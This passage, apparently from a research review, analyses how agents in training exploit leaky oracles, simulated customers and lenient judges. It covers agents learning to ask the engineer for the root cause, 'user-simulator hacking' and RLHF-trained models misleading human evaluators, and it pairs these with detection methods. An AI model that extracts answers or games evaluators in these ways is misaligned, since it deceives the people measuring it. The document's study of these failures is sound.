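An agent that asks questions should do better than one that doesn't. In one of the datasets that Ghoroghchian and colleagues built, the agent's success rate was 26.3% without questions, 66.7% with its own questions, and 86.2% when the oracle settled every point the request had left open. A higher success rate is therefore not evidence of a leak by itself, which is why their measure compares the actual oracle with a perfect one.

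The oracle that answers the agent's questions is split into two parts to show where a leak comes from. A matcher decides which open points a question addresses. If a user asks for "the top earners", for example, the open points are how many people to list and what counts as earnings. A responder then writes a reply, which should settle only the points the question addresses.

In the outage example, the open points might be when the errors began, what the error message is and whether anyone has changed the system. If the agent asks "Can you tell me more?", a matcher that is too lenient treats this as a question about all three. The responder then reports all three, as it should, and the agent gets facts it never asked for. The responder can also leak information when the matcher is right. If the agent asks only when the errors began, the reply might add the cause.

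Let J be the agent's success rate, M and R the actual matcher and responder, and M* and R* the perfect ones. Then

leakage = J(M, R) − J(M*, R*) = [J(M, R) − J(M, R*)] + [J(M, R*) − J(M*, R*)]

The first bracket is the responder's contribution and the second is the matcher's. Suppose the agent finds the cause in 70% of episodes with the actual engineer, 55% with the same matcher but perfect replies, and 45% with a perfect engineer. The leakage is then 25 percentage points, 15 from the responder and 10 from the matcher. Leakage can be negative if the actual oracle is less helpful than it should be, so an oracle that gives away some answers and misleads the agent on other tasks could have an average leakage of zero.

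A perfect oracle could require paying people to answer the agent's questions in every episode. Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead use fixed code with stored replies. This makes the code's own leakage zero by definition on three of their four tests, so those zeros don't show that the stored replies are free of unnecessary detail.

This substitute lets the researchers find the responder's contribution by replacing only the replies. They prove that the matcher's contribution can't exceed the total variation distance between the actual matcher and the perfect one. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two matchers. If the actual matcher nearly always makes the same choices as the perfect one, the distance is small and the responder accounts for almost all of the leakage.

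### What the tests of oracles found

In one test of the matcher, the agent saw a request about a different database, while the oracle kept the original task. Most of the agent's questions were therefore irrelevant, so a good matcher should have credited few of them. On the AmbiQT dataset, the matcher based on Qwen3-14B credited these questions with 9.9% of the open points, while the one based on Gemma-3-27B credited them with 70.9%.

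The agent also did better with Gemma when it had the right request, solving 69.3% of AmbiQT tasks compared with 57.7% with Qwen. Its success rate was higher with Gemma on all six datasets. A builder who picks the oracle that gives agents the highest success rate may therefore pick the one that leaks more.

With the fixed-code oracle, the agent solved 56.3% of the same tasks, 13 percentage points less than with Gemma. Some of that gap could arise because the code fails to recognise fair questions that are worded unexpectedly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from leakage.

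The two models differed much less in their replies than in their matching. In another test, where an artificial agent asked about every open point and pressed for the exact database query, the extra success due to over-disclosure differed by less than one point between the models on every dataset. The responder's access to information made a bigger difference than the choice of model. When the responder could also see the reference query, over-disclosure in reply to the agent's ordinary questions increased success by up to 7.1 points.

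### When the questioner is after the answer

The agents in those tests were mostly trying to clarify a request. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) studied students that try to extract the answer. They gave tutor models the solutions to 240 school maths problems and told them to guide the student without revealing the answer. They only prompted one student model to obtain the answer, but fine-tuned another on example conversations. They counted a leak when a digit search and then an LLM judge confirmed that the tutor had given the final answer.

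| Tutor | Leaked to the prompted student | Leaked to the trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14% | 82% |
| TutorRL, 7 billion | 17% | 83% |

The rates for the prompted student are low partly because it solved the problem itself in 61% to 75% of conversations with these tutors. TutorRL's developers had trained it to help students without giving answers away, but it leaked answers about as often as the general-purpose model of the same size.

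When the largest of these tutors did leak an answer to the trained student, it took almost 11 turns on average, so a test with short conversations would have missed many of those leaks. Zhao and colleagues also tried GPT-5, which was much better at withholding answers but sometimes gave overly transparent hints. A leak rate based on stated answers excludes these hints.

The results show that a tutor's leak rate depends heavily on who is asking. But the trained student had learned by imitating example conversations, not by reinforcement learning, so the results don't predict the leak rate in a training run.

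### Replies limited to yes or no

A builder can also restrict the oracle's replies. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten groups of tasks that require gathering information. In their version of twenty questions, GPT-4o-mini knows the secret word and may reply only "Yes", "No" or "Goal reached". Code checks each reply, and the researchers discard the episode if five attempts produce no acceptable reply.

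A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, so the oracle cannot add an explanation or a hint. Twenty such replies can distinguish about a million words, which is how the agent is meant to win. But the code checks only the form of a reply, not whether it is true. GPT-4o-mini sometimes replied "Goal reached" when the agent had not guessed the word, so the researchers used a second LLM judge to remove those false wins.

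This restriction isn't possible in the city-guessing game, where the agent may ask open questions about food, climate or landmarks. The oracle is instructed to be as informative as possible but never to volunteer the name of the city or country. In six of the ten task groups, including Wordle and Minesweeper, fixed code generates all the feedback. Wordle uses code because GPT-4o-mini couldn't reliably report which letters were right.

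### Simulated users who volunteer too much

A simulated customer can reveal information before the agent has asked any questions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. They tested seven customer models on 375 telecoms, airline, shop and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. Each customer model had instructions to reveal information gradually and wait for the agent to ask. An LLM judge then checked the customer's conduct against a list of criteria for each task.

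Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases. In one telecoms task, the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent normally has to ask for both.

Early disclosure by the customer had little effect on the agent's reward. The agent's pass rate averaged 4.3 points lower when the customer disclosed information too early, though the median effect was slightly positive. When the customer departed from its goal, for example by ending the conversation too soon, the pass rate averaged 51.5 points lower. The effect of early disclosure was easier to see in the agent's behavior. In successful episodes where the customer disclosed too early, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions.

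Altogether, 24.4% of the successful episodes contained some violation by the customer. The agent's reward was also a poor guide to which customer models followed their instructions. On the telecoms tasks, the agent passed 94.7% of the time whether the customer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini. Sonnet met all its criteria in only 47.4% of those episodes, while the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini did so in 73.7%.

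Most of these disclosures aren't answer leakage in the strict sense, because a phone number isn't a target answer and the agent was entitled to it. Premature disclosure would be more harmful in the outage example, where the engineer's instructions contain the cause. The study's list of premature disclosures also includes customers who pre-empt the agent's diagnosis.

The figures also depend on a judge that misses some failures. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and applied them, and one author checked a sample. A separate check by code found 54 telecoms conversations in which the customer had omitted a required action. In 23 of them, the judge had passed the customer on every criterion.

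In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found violations in a larger share of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. With the five existing designs they tested for simulated customers, the customer had broken at least one rule in 48.1% to 60.6% of these episodes. The share was 33.6% with their own design, which keeps the customer's unfinished goals in a separate list.

These percentages cover every kind of violation, including invented details and forgotten goals, so they don't measure leaks alone. Zheng and colleagues read the conversations and found that in many of the doubtful successes, the customer revealed important information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. They warn that training on success alone could teach agents to exploit such customers. The two studies used different customer models, criteria and judges, so the gap between 24.4% and roughly half doesn't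 show that one set of customers revealed more than the other.

### Why the final score hides the leak

An agent that submits a leaked answer earns the reward because the answer is correct, as in the earlier case where the engineer mentioned the certificate. The score depends only on the submission and the target answer, so a stricter comparison wouldn't expose the leak.

Suppose the agent can diagnose 40% of outages without help, and the engineer reveals the cause in 30% of episodes, regardless of difficulty. If the agent always uses a leaked answer, its success rate is

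40% + (60% × 30%) = 58%

The builder would see a success rate 18 points too high and could easily mistake it for a more capable agent.

The leak rate in this example is 30%, but success rises by only 18 points because the agent would have solved some of those outages anyway. For an agent that can diagnose 95% of outages on its own, the same leaks would add only 1.5 points. This may be one reason early disclosure barely changed GPT-5.5's pass rate. The leakage measure used by Ghoroghchian and colleagues is based on success, so it can be close to zero even when an oracle often leaks answers to a strong agent.

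Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily expose the leak. One group of tasks in the study by Tajwar and colleagues closely resembles the outage example. GPT-4o-mini plays a customer with a technical problem, such as a refrigerator that beeps and doesn't cool properly. It is told the solution, which is to close the door, and told not to reveal it. A judge checks whether the agent has found the solution, but sees only the agent's message, the problem and the solution. If the customer let slip that the door was open and the agent then suggested closing it, the judge would correctly confirm the solution without seeing the leak.

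## What a leaked answer teaches the model

How strongly training reinforces a question that draws out the answer depends on the other episodes in the group.

### Eight attempts at one outage

Suppose the agent attempts the payment outage eight times. In six episodes it investigates by asking about symptoms, and it finds the cause in one of those six. In the other two it extracts the answer by asking the engineer what to write under "root cause" in the incident report. Three of the eight episodes earn a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

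| What the agent did | Episodes | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated and found the cause | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Investigated and submitted a wrong cause | 5 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Extracted the cause from the engineer | 2 | 1 | +1.29 |

The evaluator made no mistakes, but training still moves the agent away from investigating, because the six investigations have an average advantage of −0.43 and the two extractions average +1.29. If the engineer had refused to name the cause, both extractions would have failed and received −0.38 each. The one honest success would have received +2.65, about twice what it receives with the leak, and the six investigations would have averaged +0.13.

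The same arithmetic works for any mixture of the two strategies. Let e be the share of episodes in which the agent extracts the answer, s_E and s_I the success rates of extraction and investigation, and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Then

average advantage of extraction = (1 − e)(s_E − s_I) / σ

average advantage of investigation = −e(s_E − s_I) / σ

Training favors extracting the leaked answer over investigating the outage whenever extraction succeeds more often. The difference in success rates is small for an agent that can already diagnose most outages and large on outages it usually fails to diagnose. An agent that never tries extraction can't learn it this way, but if it tries and succeeds once by chance, that is enough for training to start reinforcing extraction.

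The next table shows what happens as extraction spreads, assuming that extraction always works on the leaky engineer and never on a strict one, and that investigation keeps succeeding one time in six.

| Episodes with extraction | Success in training | Success with a strict engineer | Average advantage, extraction | Average advantage, investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% | – | 0 |
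| 25% | 38% | 13% | +1.29 | −0.43 |
| 50% | 58% | 8% | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| 75% | 79% | 4% | +0.51 | −1.54 |
| All | 100% | 0% | 0 | – |

In the last row every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing. If an engineer opened every conversation by stating the cause, this would happen from the first training step, wasting computing but not teaching the agent to extract answers. However, these groups also don't train an agent that already extracts answers to go back to investigating.

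What the agent learns also depends on whether its own behaviour triggers the leak. If the engineer names the cause in a random third of episodes, whatever the agent asks, the leak doesn't make any one question more likely to earn reward than another. Training still favours submitting any cause the engineer mentions. If the engineer names the cause only when the agent asks in a certain way, training also favours asking that way.

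### Signs during training

In the table, success in training rises from 17% to 100% while success with a strict engineer falls to zero. Real progress at diagnosis would raise both. A builder can check for this problem by saving copies of the agent during training and testing each one with a second oracle that gives only the permitted observations. If the gap between the two success rates widens from one copy to the next, the agent is probably learning to exploit the leak.

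How to interpret the gap depends on the second oracle. Fixed code may fail to recognise a fair question. Another language model might also leak, which would hide the problem, or might phrase its replies so differently that the agent does worse for unrelated reasons. Using an engineer who never replies is a harsh test, because honest investigation needs replies too. This test is informative mainly on outages that the agent could once diagnose from the alert and the system's logs alone. If the agent no longer solves those, it has probably come to depend on the engineer.

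Another sign that extraction is spreading is that the agent's questions depend less on the task. For example, "What should I put under root cause?" works for any outage, while "When did card payments start to fail?" suits only one kind of alert. The swapped-task test, in which the oracle answers about a different task from the one the agent reads, can detect this change because an all-purpose question still works after the swap.

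Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading this test can be for leakage through the matcher, the part of the oracle that determines which open points a question addresses. Suppose the agent may ask up to B questions and draws each one, with probability p, from a repertoire that doesn't depend on the task. The leakage with swapped tasks differs from the leakage with the right tasks by at most 2(1 − pᴮ), where 1 means all the open points. With ten questions and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.19. With p = 0.90 it is 1.30, which is too loose to be useful. The guarantee helps only when nearly all the agent's questions don't depend on the task.

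Shorter conversations are a weaker sign that an agent is extracting answers, because an agent that has learned to ask better questions also asks fewer.

### Leakage before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from the same study, because Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured leakage before and after training. They trained only the agent's question-asking model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and left the separate model that wrote the database query unchanged. During training, fixed code with stored replies acted as the oracle.

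The main reward scored the agent's questions, not its final query. Precision is the share of questions that settle at least one new open point, and recall is the share of open points that the questions settle. The reward is their harmonic mean, F1. If an outage has three open points and the agent asks four questions, two of which each settle a different point, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and the reward is 0.57. When a request was already clear, the agent earned 1 for asking nothing and 0 for asking anything.

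An agent gains nothing under this reward from a reply that gives away the final answer. But it can earn the full reward of 1 with one vague question if a lenient matcher counts that question as covering all three points. Training therefore reinforces different kinds of leak depending on the reward chosen.

Training improved the questions on all six datasets and the final success rate on five. These figures come from tests with the fixed-code oracle:

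| Dataset | Success, before → after | Open points settled, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (used in training) | 59.5% → 71.9% | 67.7% → 83.4% |
| EW-Bird | 69.0% → 72.2% | 69.8% → 79.3% |
| TACO | 72.8% → 77.0% | 85.1% → 89.8% |
| AmbiQT | 56.3% → 59.4% | 58.3% → 65.0% |
| Ambrosia | 35.0% → 37.3% | 71.7% → 81.8% |
| BIRD-Interact | 9.7% → 9.7% | 57.7% → 65.1% |

The Bird figures come from tasks held out of training. The oracle returned only stored text, so the agent couldn't have raised these scores by getting new hints from it. On BIRD-Interact, better questions didn't help because the queries were too hard for the model that wrote them.

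The researchers then tested the trained agent on five datasets with two language models as oracles, neither of which was used in this training run. With Qwen3-14B, leakage through the replies was lower on all five datasets than before training. With Gemma-3-27B, it rose on two datasets, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and the largest fall was 3.2 points.

The swapped-task test was more worrying. With Gemma, the credit the agent earned for questions about the wrong task rose on four of the five datasets. It rose by 11.0 points on AmbiQT and 5.7 on Ambrosia, compared with 3.7 and 0.4 for the fixed code. The agent had never trained with Gemma, so it can't have learned that model's weaknesses. It seems to have learned broad wordings that a lenient matcher accepts whatever the task. An agent trained with an oracle that leaks nothing new may therefore still draw out leaks later.

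Another version of the agent was trained with Qwen3-14B as the oracle and rewarded only when its final query was correct. On average, it asked worse questions than the version rewarded for its questions, and it succeeded less often. The replies it received leaked more in nine of ten combinations of dataset and oracle, as one would expect if rewarding correct final answers encourages an agent to extract them. But the gap was statistically clear in only one of the ten, and the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance showed no clear difference. All ten also compare the same two trained models, which had unequal amounts of training. Whether rewarding final answers increases leakage remains unsettled.

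### Overfitting to a simulated customer

An agent can do worse with a new oracle even if the old one never leaked an answer. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 database tasks in fields such as travel and insurance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer during training. In one experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the customer's temperature set to either 0.1, which makes its wording predictable, or 1.0.

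The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, first with the familiar customer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and then with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The agent trained at 0.1 kept its high scores throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-4.1 its score on the shop tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other.

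The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that elicit extra hints or favourable replies, but they didn't count hints. The simulated customer's instructions also omitted the solution steps and internal identifiers, and only the evaluator had the required final database. The customer could have revealed its requests too early, but it had no complete answer to reveal. The experiment therefore shows overfitting to a simulator, and leakage is only one possible explanation. The higher training reward alone doesn't show overfitting, since a predictable customer may be easier to serve.

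The finding also affects how to read the paper's main result, that training raised τ²-bench success from 40.7% to 79.5%. Zeng and colleagues measured both figures with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model that played the customer in training. For several of the rival models in their comparison, GPT-4.1 played the customer instead. The main training run used a temperature of 1.0, which should have reduced overfitting, but some of the gain could still come from familiarity with the customer model.

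Their training method also adjusts the credit for single actions, which might seem a remedy for leaks. The advantage of action t in episode i becomes

Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ + min(rₜ, 0)

Here rₜ measures how much closer the action brought the database to its required state. If the action broke a rule, rₜ is a fixed penalty instead. A harmful change therefore loses credit even in a successful episode. But asking the engineer for the root cause changes no records, so rₜ is 0 and the question keeps its full +1.29.

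### Dialogues written with full knowledge

Hidden knowledge can affect a model even without reinforcement learning. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation. In one, a single language model wrote both sides with access to both characters' private information. In the other, two models each played one character and had only that character's information.

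In one task, two strangers at a party, each with a list of friends, have to find out whether they have a friend in common. When a single model wrote the whole dialogue, the mutual friend's name first appeared 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% when separate models played the guests. In one single-model script, a guest soon asks whether the other knows Jacob, the mutual friend. The model could not have picked the right name so early and so reliably without seeing both lists.

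The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 dialogues written with full knowledge, then had it play single characters without that knowledge. It hardly improved on cooperative tasks. In the published example of such a task, the fine-tuned model suggests one friend at a time, as the training dialogues do, and fails to find the match. The original GPT-3.5 lists five names at once and finds it.

The fine-tuned model scored much better at bargaining, but probably not because it bargained well. Conversations between separate models ended in an agreed sale 30% of the time, compared with 94% for the scripts and 93% for the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to an overly agreeable style that the model copied from the scripts.

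This study is a more direct case of leakage than the LOGIGEN experiment, because its training dialogues clearly depended on information the characters shouldn't have had. But GPT-3.5 learned by imitating text, and no reward favoured extracting the friend's name. The study shows that a model can copy the way a well-informed speaker talks without having the information that made this way of talking effective.

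### Leakage without a conversation

Some newer training methods deliberately have a model imitate a better-informed copy of itself. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, attempts a problem with only the problem in its prompt. A second copy, the teacher, also has privileged information, usually a reference solution. The teacher scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the student wrote, and the trainer adjusts the student to agree with the teacher. The solution affects the student only through these scores.

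The method is attractive because it provides detailed feedback without a larger model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review, reports that the method's founding paper used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the group-relative training in the comparison used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. In one comparison, each training step still took about twice as long because the teacher also has to process the response.

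Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimizes as an average over problems and responses:

L = E[(1/N) Σₜ D(p_T(· | x, r, y before t), p_S(· | x, y before t))]

Here x is the problem, r the privileged information, and y the student's response of N tokens. At each position t, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, given the part of the response already written. D measures how far apart they are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p_T × log(p_T / p_S) over every token in the vocabulary (about 150,000 for Qwen3). Trainers usually cap each token's contribution so that a few tokens can't dominate.

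Suppose the agent in the outage example hasn't yet asked the engineer anything and writes "The cause is probably the". The teacher's prompt contains the target answer. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three possible next words:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| certificate | 0.20 | 0.90 | Up |
| network | 0.50 | 0.05 | Down |
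| database | 0.30 | 0.05 | Down |

The divergence is 1.15, and training reduces it by making "certificate" more likely. This correction comes entirely from the target answer, since nothing the student has read favours that word over the others.

The student can't reproduce such corrections on a new outage, because it won't have the answer then. It can at best match the teacher's average probabilities across outages that look alike at that point. If an expired certificate is the cause in 60% of them, the average probability for that cause is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. The student therefore learns to name the most common cause before it has investigated.

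A second shortcut concerns how the student reasons. At the start of training, if teacher and student run in the same mode, they differ only in the reference. For any token v, the gap between them is

log p(v | x, r, y before t) − log p(v | x, y before t)

Robert and Qader, following Shen and colleagues, describe the change in a token's log-probability when the reference is added to the prompt as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the reference. It is positive for tokens that the reference makes more likely. It tends to be negative for words such as "wait" and "maybe", because a model with the answer in its prompt has less reason to hesitate. If the reference lowers the probability of "wait" from 0.10 to 0.02, the change is −1.61, and the student learns to write the word less often. But without the answer, the student needs those pauses to notice a mistake and try another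 approach.

Experiments in the review are consistent with this explanation. Kaur and colleagues tested five models that reason at length before answering and found that accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a less visible decline in Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become slightly more reliable on familiar problems but had lost some of its less common solutions.

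### Comparing what the teacher receives

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps if the student could work it out from what it will have at test time. A teacher given the note "check when each component expires" favours a step that the agent can take on any outage, while one given "expired certificate" favours a conclusion that the agent may have no way to reach. The review ranks the final answer alone as the riskiest choice, followed by a worked solution, and ranks plans, hints and feedback on errors as safer. According to the review, the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

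Two of the experiments it describes partly support the rule. Kara and Ersoy used a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher had the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than students trained with a group-relative method on a right-or-wrong reward. The reference solution therefore still led to scores nearly 11 points higher than the right-or-wrong reward did. The critique may have worked better because the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the response, including where the student was already right.

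Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of privileged information on C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese. Without any, the student scored 63.0. Giving the teacher the final answer lowered this to 59.5, while hints about each step raised it to 71.3. But their teacher was a stronger model than the student, so this wasn't self-distillation. When Kaur and colleagues gave the answer alone to a teacher of the same strength, the student neither improved nor got worse.

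Hints can contain the answer too. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) told a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short hints for 4,953 maths problems without revealing the final answer. They found the answer in 55 hints, about 1.1%, and removed these before training.

Their main experiment gave some teachers the solution to a different problem. If the student benefits from the content of the correct solution, an unrelated one should help less. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. The student always answered without it, and the teacher used either mode. These are average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks:

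| Teacher | Privileged information | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Without reasoning | Correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Without reasoning | Solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| With reasoning | Correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| With reasoning | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

After maths training, the unrelated solution led to a score 8 points higher than the correct one did. This could be because the correct solution taught shortcuts, which an unrelated one can't do because it doesn't reveal the answer. The result could also fit with any worked solution encouraging a useful style, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

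No single ranking of privileged information fits all the results for the smaller models. With a reasoning teacher, adding the correct solution helped the 4-billion-parameter model on all three maths competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on two. But after science training, the smallest model did better on all three science benchmarks when its teacher had no solution.

Shrestha and Tessier also checked whether the student's predictions moved in the same direction as the correct solution had moved the teacher's. When the teacher didn't reason, the student's predictions moved less in that direction than in the direction a different problem's solution had moved the teacher's. When the teacher did reason, they moved only slightly more in the correct solution's direction. So although the correct solution clearly changed the teacher's predictions, there was little sign that the student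 had learned that particular solution.

The teacher's reasoning mode may explain some of the gains. Li and colleagues paired a student that didn't reason with a teacher that did, then tested the trained student with reasoning switched on. Average accuracy on competition maths across three Qwen3 models rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4% when it didn't. Most of the small gain therefore didn't depend on giving the teacher the solution.

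The two studies got very different results when neither copy reasoned at length and the teacher had the correct solution. Li and colleagues' average accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.2%, while Shrestha and Tessier's average rose from 35.6 to 59.5. Their benchmarks only partly overlap, and their training settings differed. Li and colleagues normally trained for 100 steps on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, while Shrestha and Tessier trained for 300 steps and allowed up to 4,096 tokens on maths. Longer training doesn't explain the better result, because accuracy generally fell over the course of Li and colleagues' longer runs.

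Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. AIME, a maths competition that both studies used, has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth more than three points. Robert and Qader report that changing only the random seed can move such scores by up to 15 points, and that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once. Averaging several answers to each question reduces noise within a test, but not the variation between training runs.

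Measuring the shortcuts themselves would be more informative than comparing final scores. According to Robert and Qader, a method called AR-OPD does this by comparing a teacher that has the full solution with one that has only the first half of it, without the answer. The student then learns from a mixture:

target = p_half + 0.6 × (p_full − p_half)

If the half solution gives "certificate" a probability of 0.30 and the full solution gives it 0.90, the student's target is 0.66 instead of 0.90, which still includes 60% of the difference that the second half makes. Shortcuts fell by more than 20% with this mixture, which is some of the clearest evidence that part of what a student learns from a full solution is specific to having the answer.

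The training loss gives little warning of such problems. Li and colleagues found that the initial gap between teacher and student didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall, and that training could run smoothly while the student got worse. Developers have to test the model without the hidden information to find out what it has learned.

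## What human labels add, and what they cost

Rules and LLM judges both depend on people, who write the answer keys for rules and the labels used to measure how often a judge is wrong. People can contribute to training in four ways, and the amount of work grows with a different quantity in each.

| Use of people | What they produce | The work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring episodes directly | A score for every attempt | The number of attempts in training |
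| Training a reward model | Scores or preferences on a sample of outputs | The size of the sample |
| Writing answers, rubrics or demonstrations | A key, a list of criteria or a worked example | The number of tasks |
| Checking automated verdicts | A second verdict on a sample of episodes | The number of checks |

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts judged each pair, giving about 17,000 verdicts. The study used these verdicts to train a model that writes a rubric for each new query, so the experts didn't have to read every later report.

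### The cost of scoring every attempt

Suppose a training run has 500 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each task. That makes 256,000 episodes. If a person takes five minutes to read and score an episode, the scoring takes about 21,300 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. It also delays training, because the trainer can't update the model until the scores arrive. One person would need nearly 43 hours to score the 512 episodes in each step. Fifty people would need 51 minutes per step, or about 18 days of scoring around the clock for the whole run.

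Runs of this size are realistic. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to find and call software tools. They ran 128 training steps, each with 256 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 262,144 episodes. An LLM judge scored the answers, except on tasks that code could check.

Five minutes may also be too little for expert work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experienced engineers took an average of 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of plans and programs for testing an agent. At that rate, scoring 256,000 episodes would take about 290,000 hours, although scoring one episode is probably easier than comparing two such pieces of work.

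Fewer papers report what human labels cost than how long they take. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine texts, or about $1.11 per score. At that price, scoring each of the 256,000 episodes once would cost about $284,000, or twice that with two people scoring each text, as in RAVEL. In the SpyRL study described earlier, using GPT-4o as a judge cost less than two cents per attempt.

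Detailed rubrics increase the work further. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators checked 12 research reports against 3,695 rubric criteria in total, about 308 per report. Two people labelled each criterion for each report and a third settled disagreements, so each report needed more than 600 human verdicts. Judging a report automatically cost an average of $0.27 in model calls.

### How often judges and people agree

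An LLM judge usually does most of the scoring, so builders use human labels mainly to check it. Yue and colleagues' judge answers three questions about each episode: whether the agent completed the request (quality), whether the tools' results support its claims (faithfulness), and whether those results contain enough evidence (utility). On 100 human-labelled episodes, its verdicts matched the human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility.

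The combined reward may be less reliable than these figures suggest, because an episode earns the full reward only if the judge answers yes to all three questions. All three verdicts match the human labels in 53% to 81% of episodes, depending on how often the judge's errors occur in the same episodes. Yue and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on a label, so some of the mismatches could be human mistakes.

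Prasad and colleagues checked the two judges that had identified reward hacking in their BAITBENCH tasks against human labels. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 usable cases (76%). The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so they present the result as an audit of disagreements, not an estimate of accuracy. The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, but the human label differed from theirs in five of those, so agreement between two judges does not prove that they are right.

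Experts also disagree with each other. Studies often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table also includes *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), in which each expert wrote a rubric before scoring answers to business cases.

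| Study | What two experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report met one criterion (3,695 pairs) | κ = 0.84 |
| *RAVEL* | The quality of a text | κ = 0.71 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which of two reports was better (5,651 pairs) | 71.4%, or κ of about 0.43 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | An answer's score, using their own rubrics | 46.7% of scores within ten percentage points |

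These results can't all be ranked against each other, because they come from different tasks. The judge in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) agreed with human labels 96.9% of the time, far more often than the experts who compared research reports agreed with each other. But the judge decided single rubric items, while the experts chose between whole reports, which is more a matter of taste.

Measured agreement can also depend on which labels the judge is compared with. *Continual Learning Exam* used labels that people had settled on after resolving their disagreements, so the judge didn't have to match any one person's opinion. In the report comparisons, two experts agreed 71% of the time, but an expert agreed with the majority of the three about 86% of the time on average, counting the expert's own vote. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two of the three were in the majority on the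 rest, which gives 0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3, or 0.86.

*Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, separately compares the two human graders with each other, the judge with the human graders, and the judge and human graders each with a final reference grade. The person who sets the reference grade sees both human graders' scores and reasons, which probably brings that grade closer to their views.

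Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. On the business cases, 40% of automated scores fell within ten points of a human score, while two human scores were that close 46.7% of the time. On one case, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The result still depends on how the question is worded, because experts in the same study rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable.

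### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

Agreement between people doesn't reveal errors they share. A model trained on human approval might learn to produce work that only looks right, just as models learn to fool LLM judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model according to people's preferences, usually through a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) claimed that models trained this way to answer questions about long stories and to write programs became better at convincing human evaluators without becoming better at the tasks.

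Another experiment in the paper rewarded only correct work. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure".

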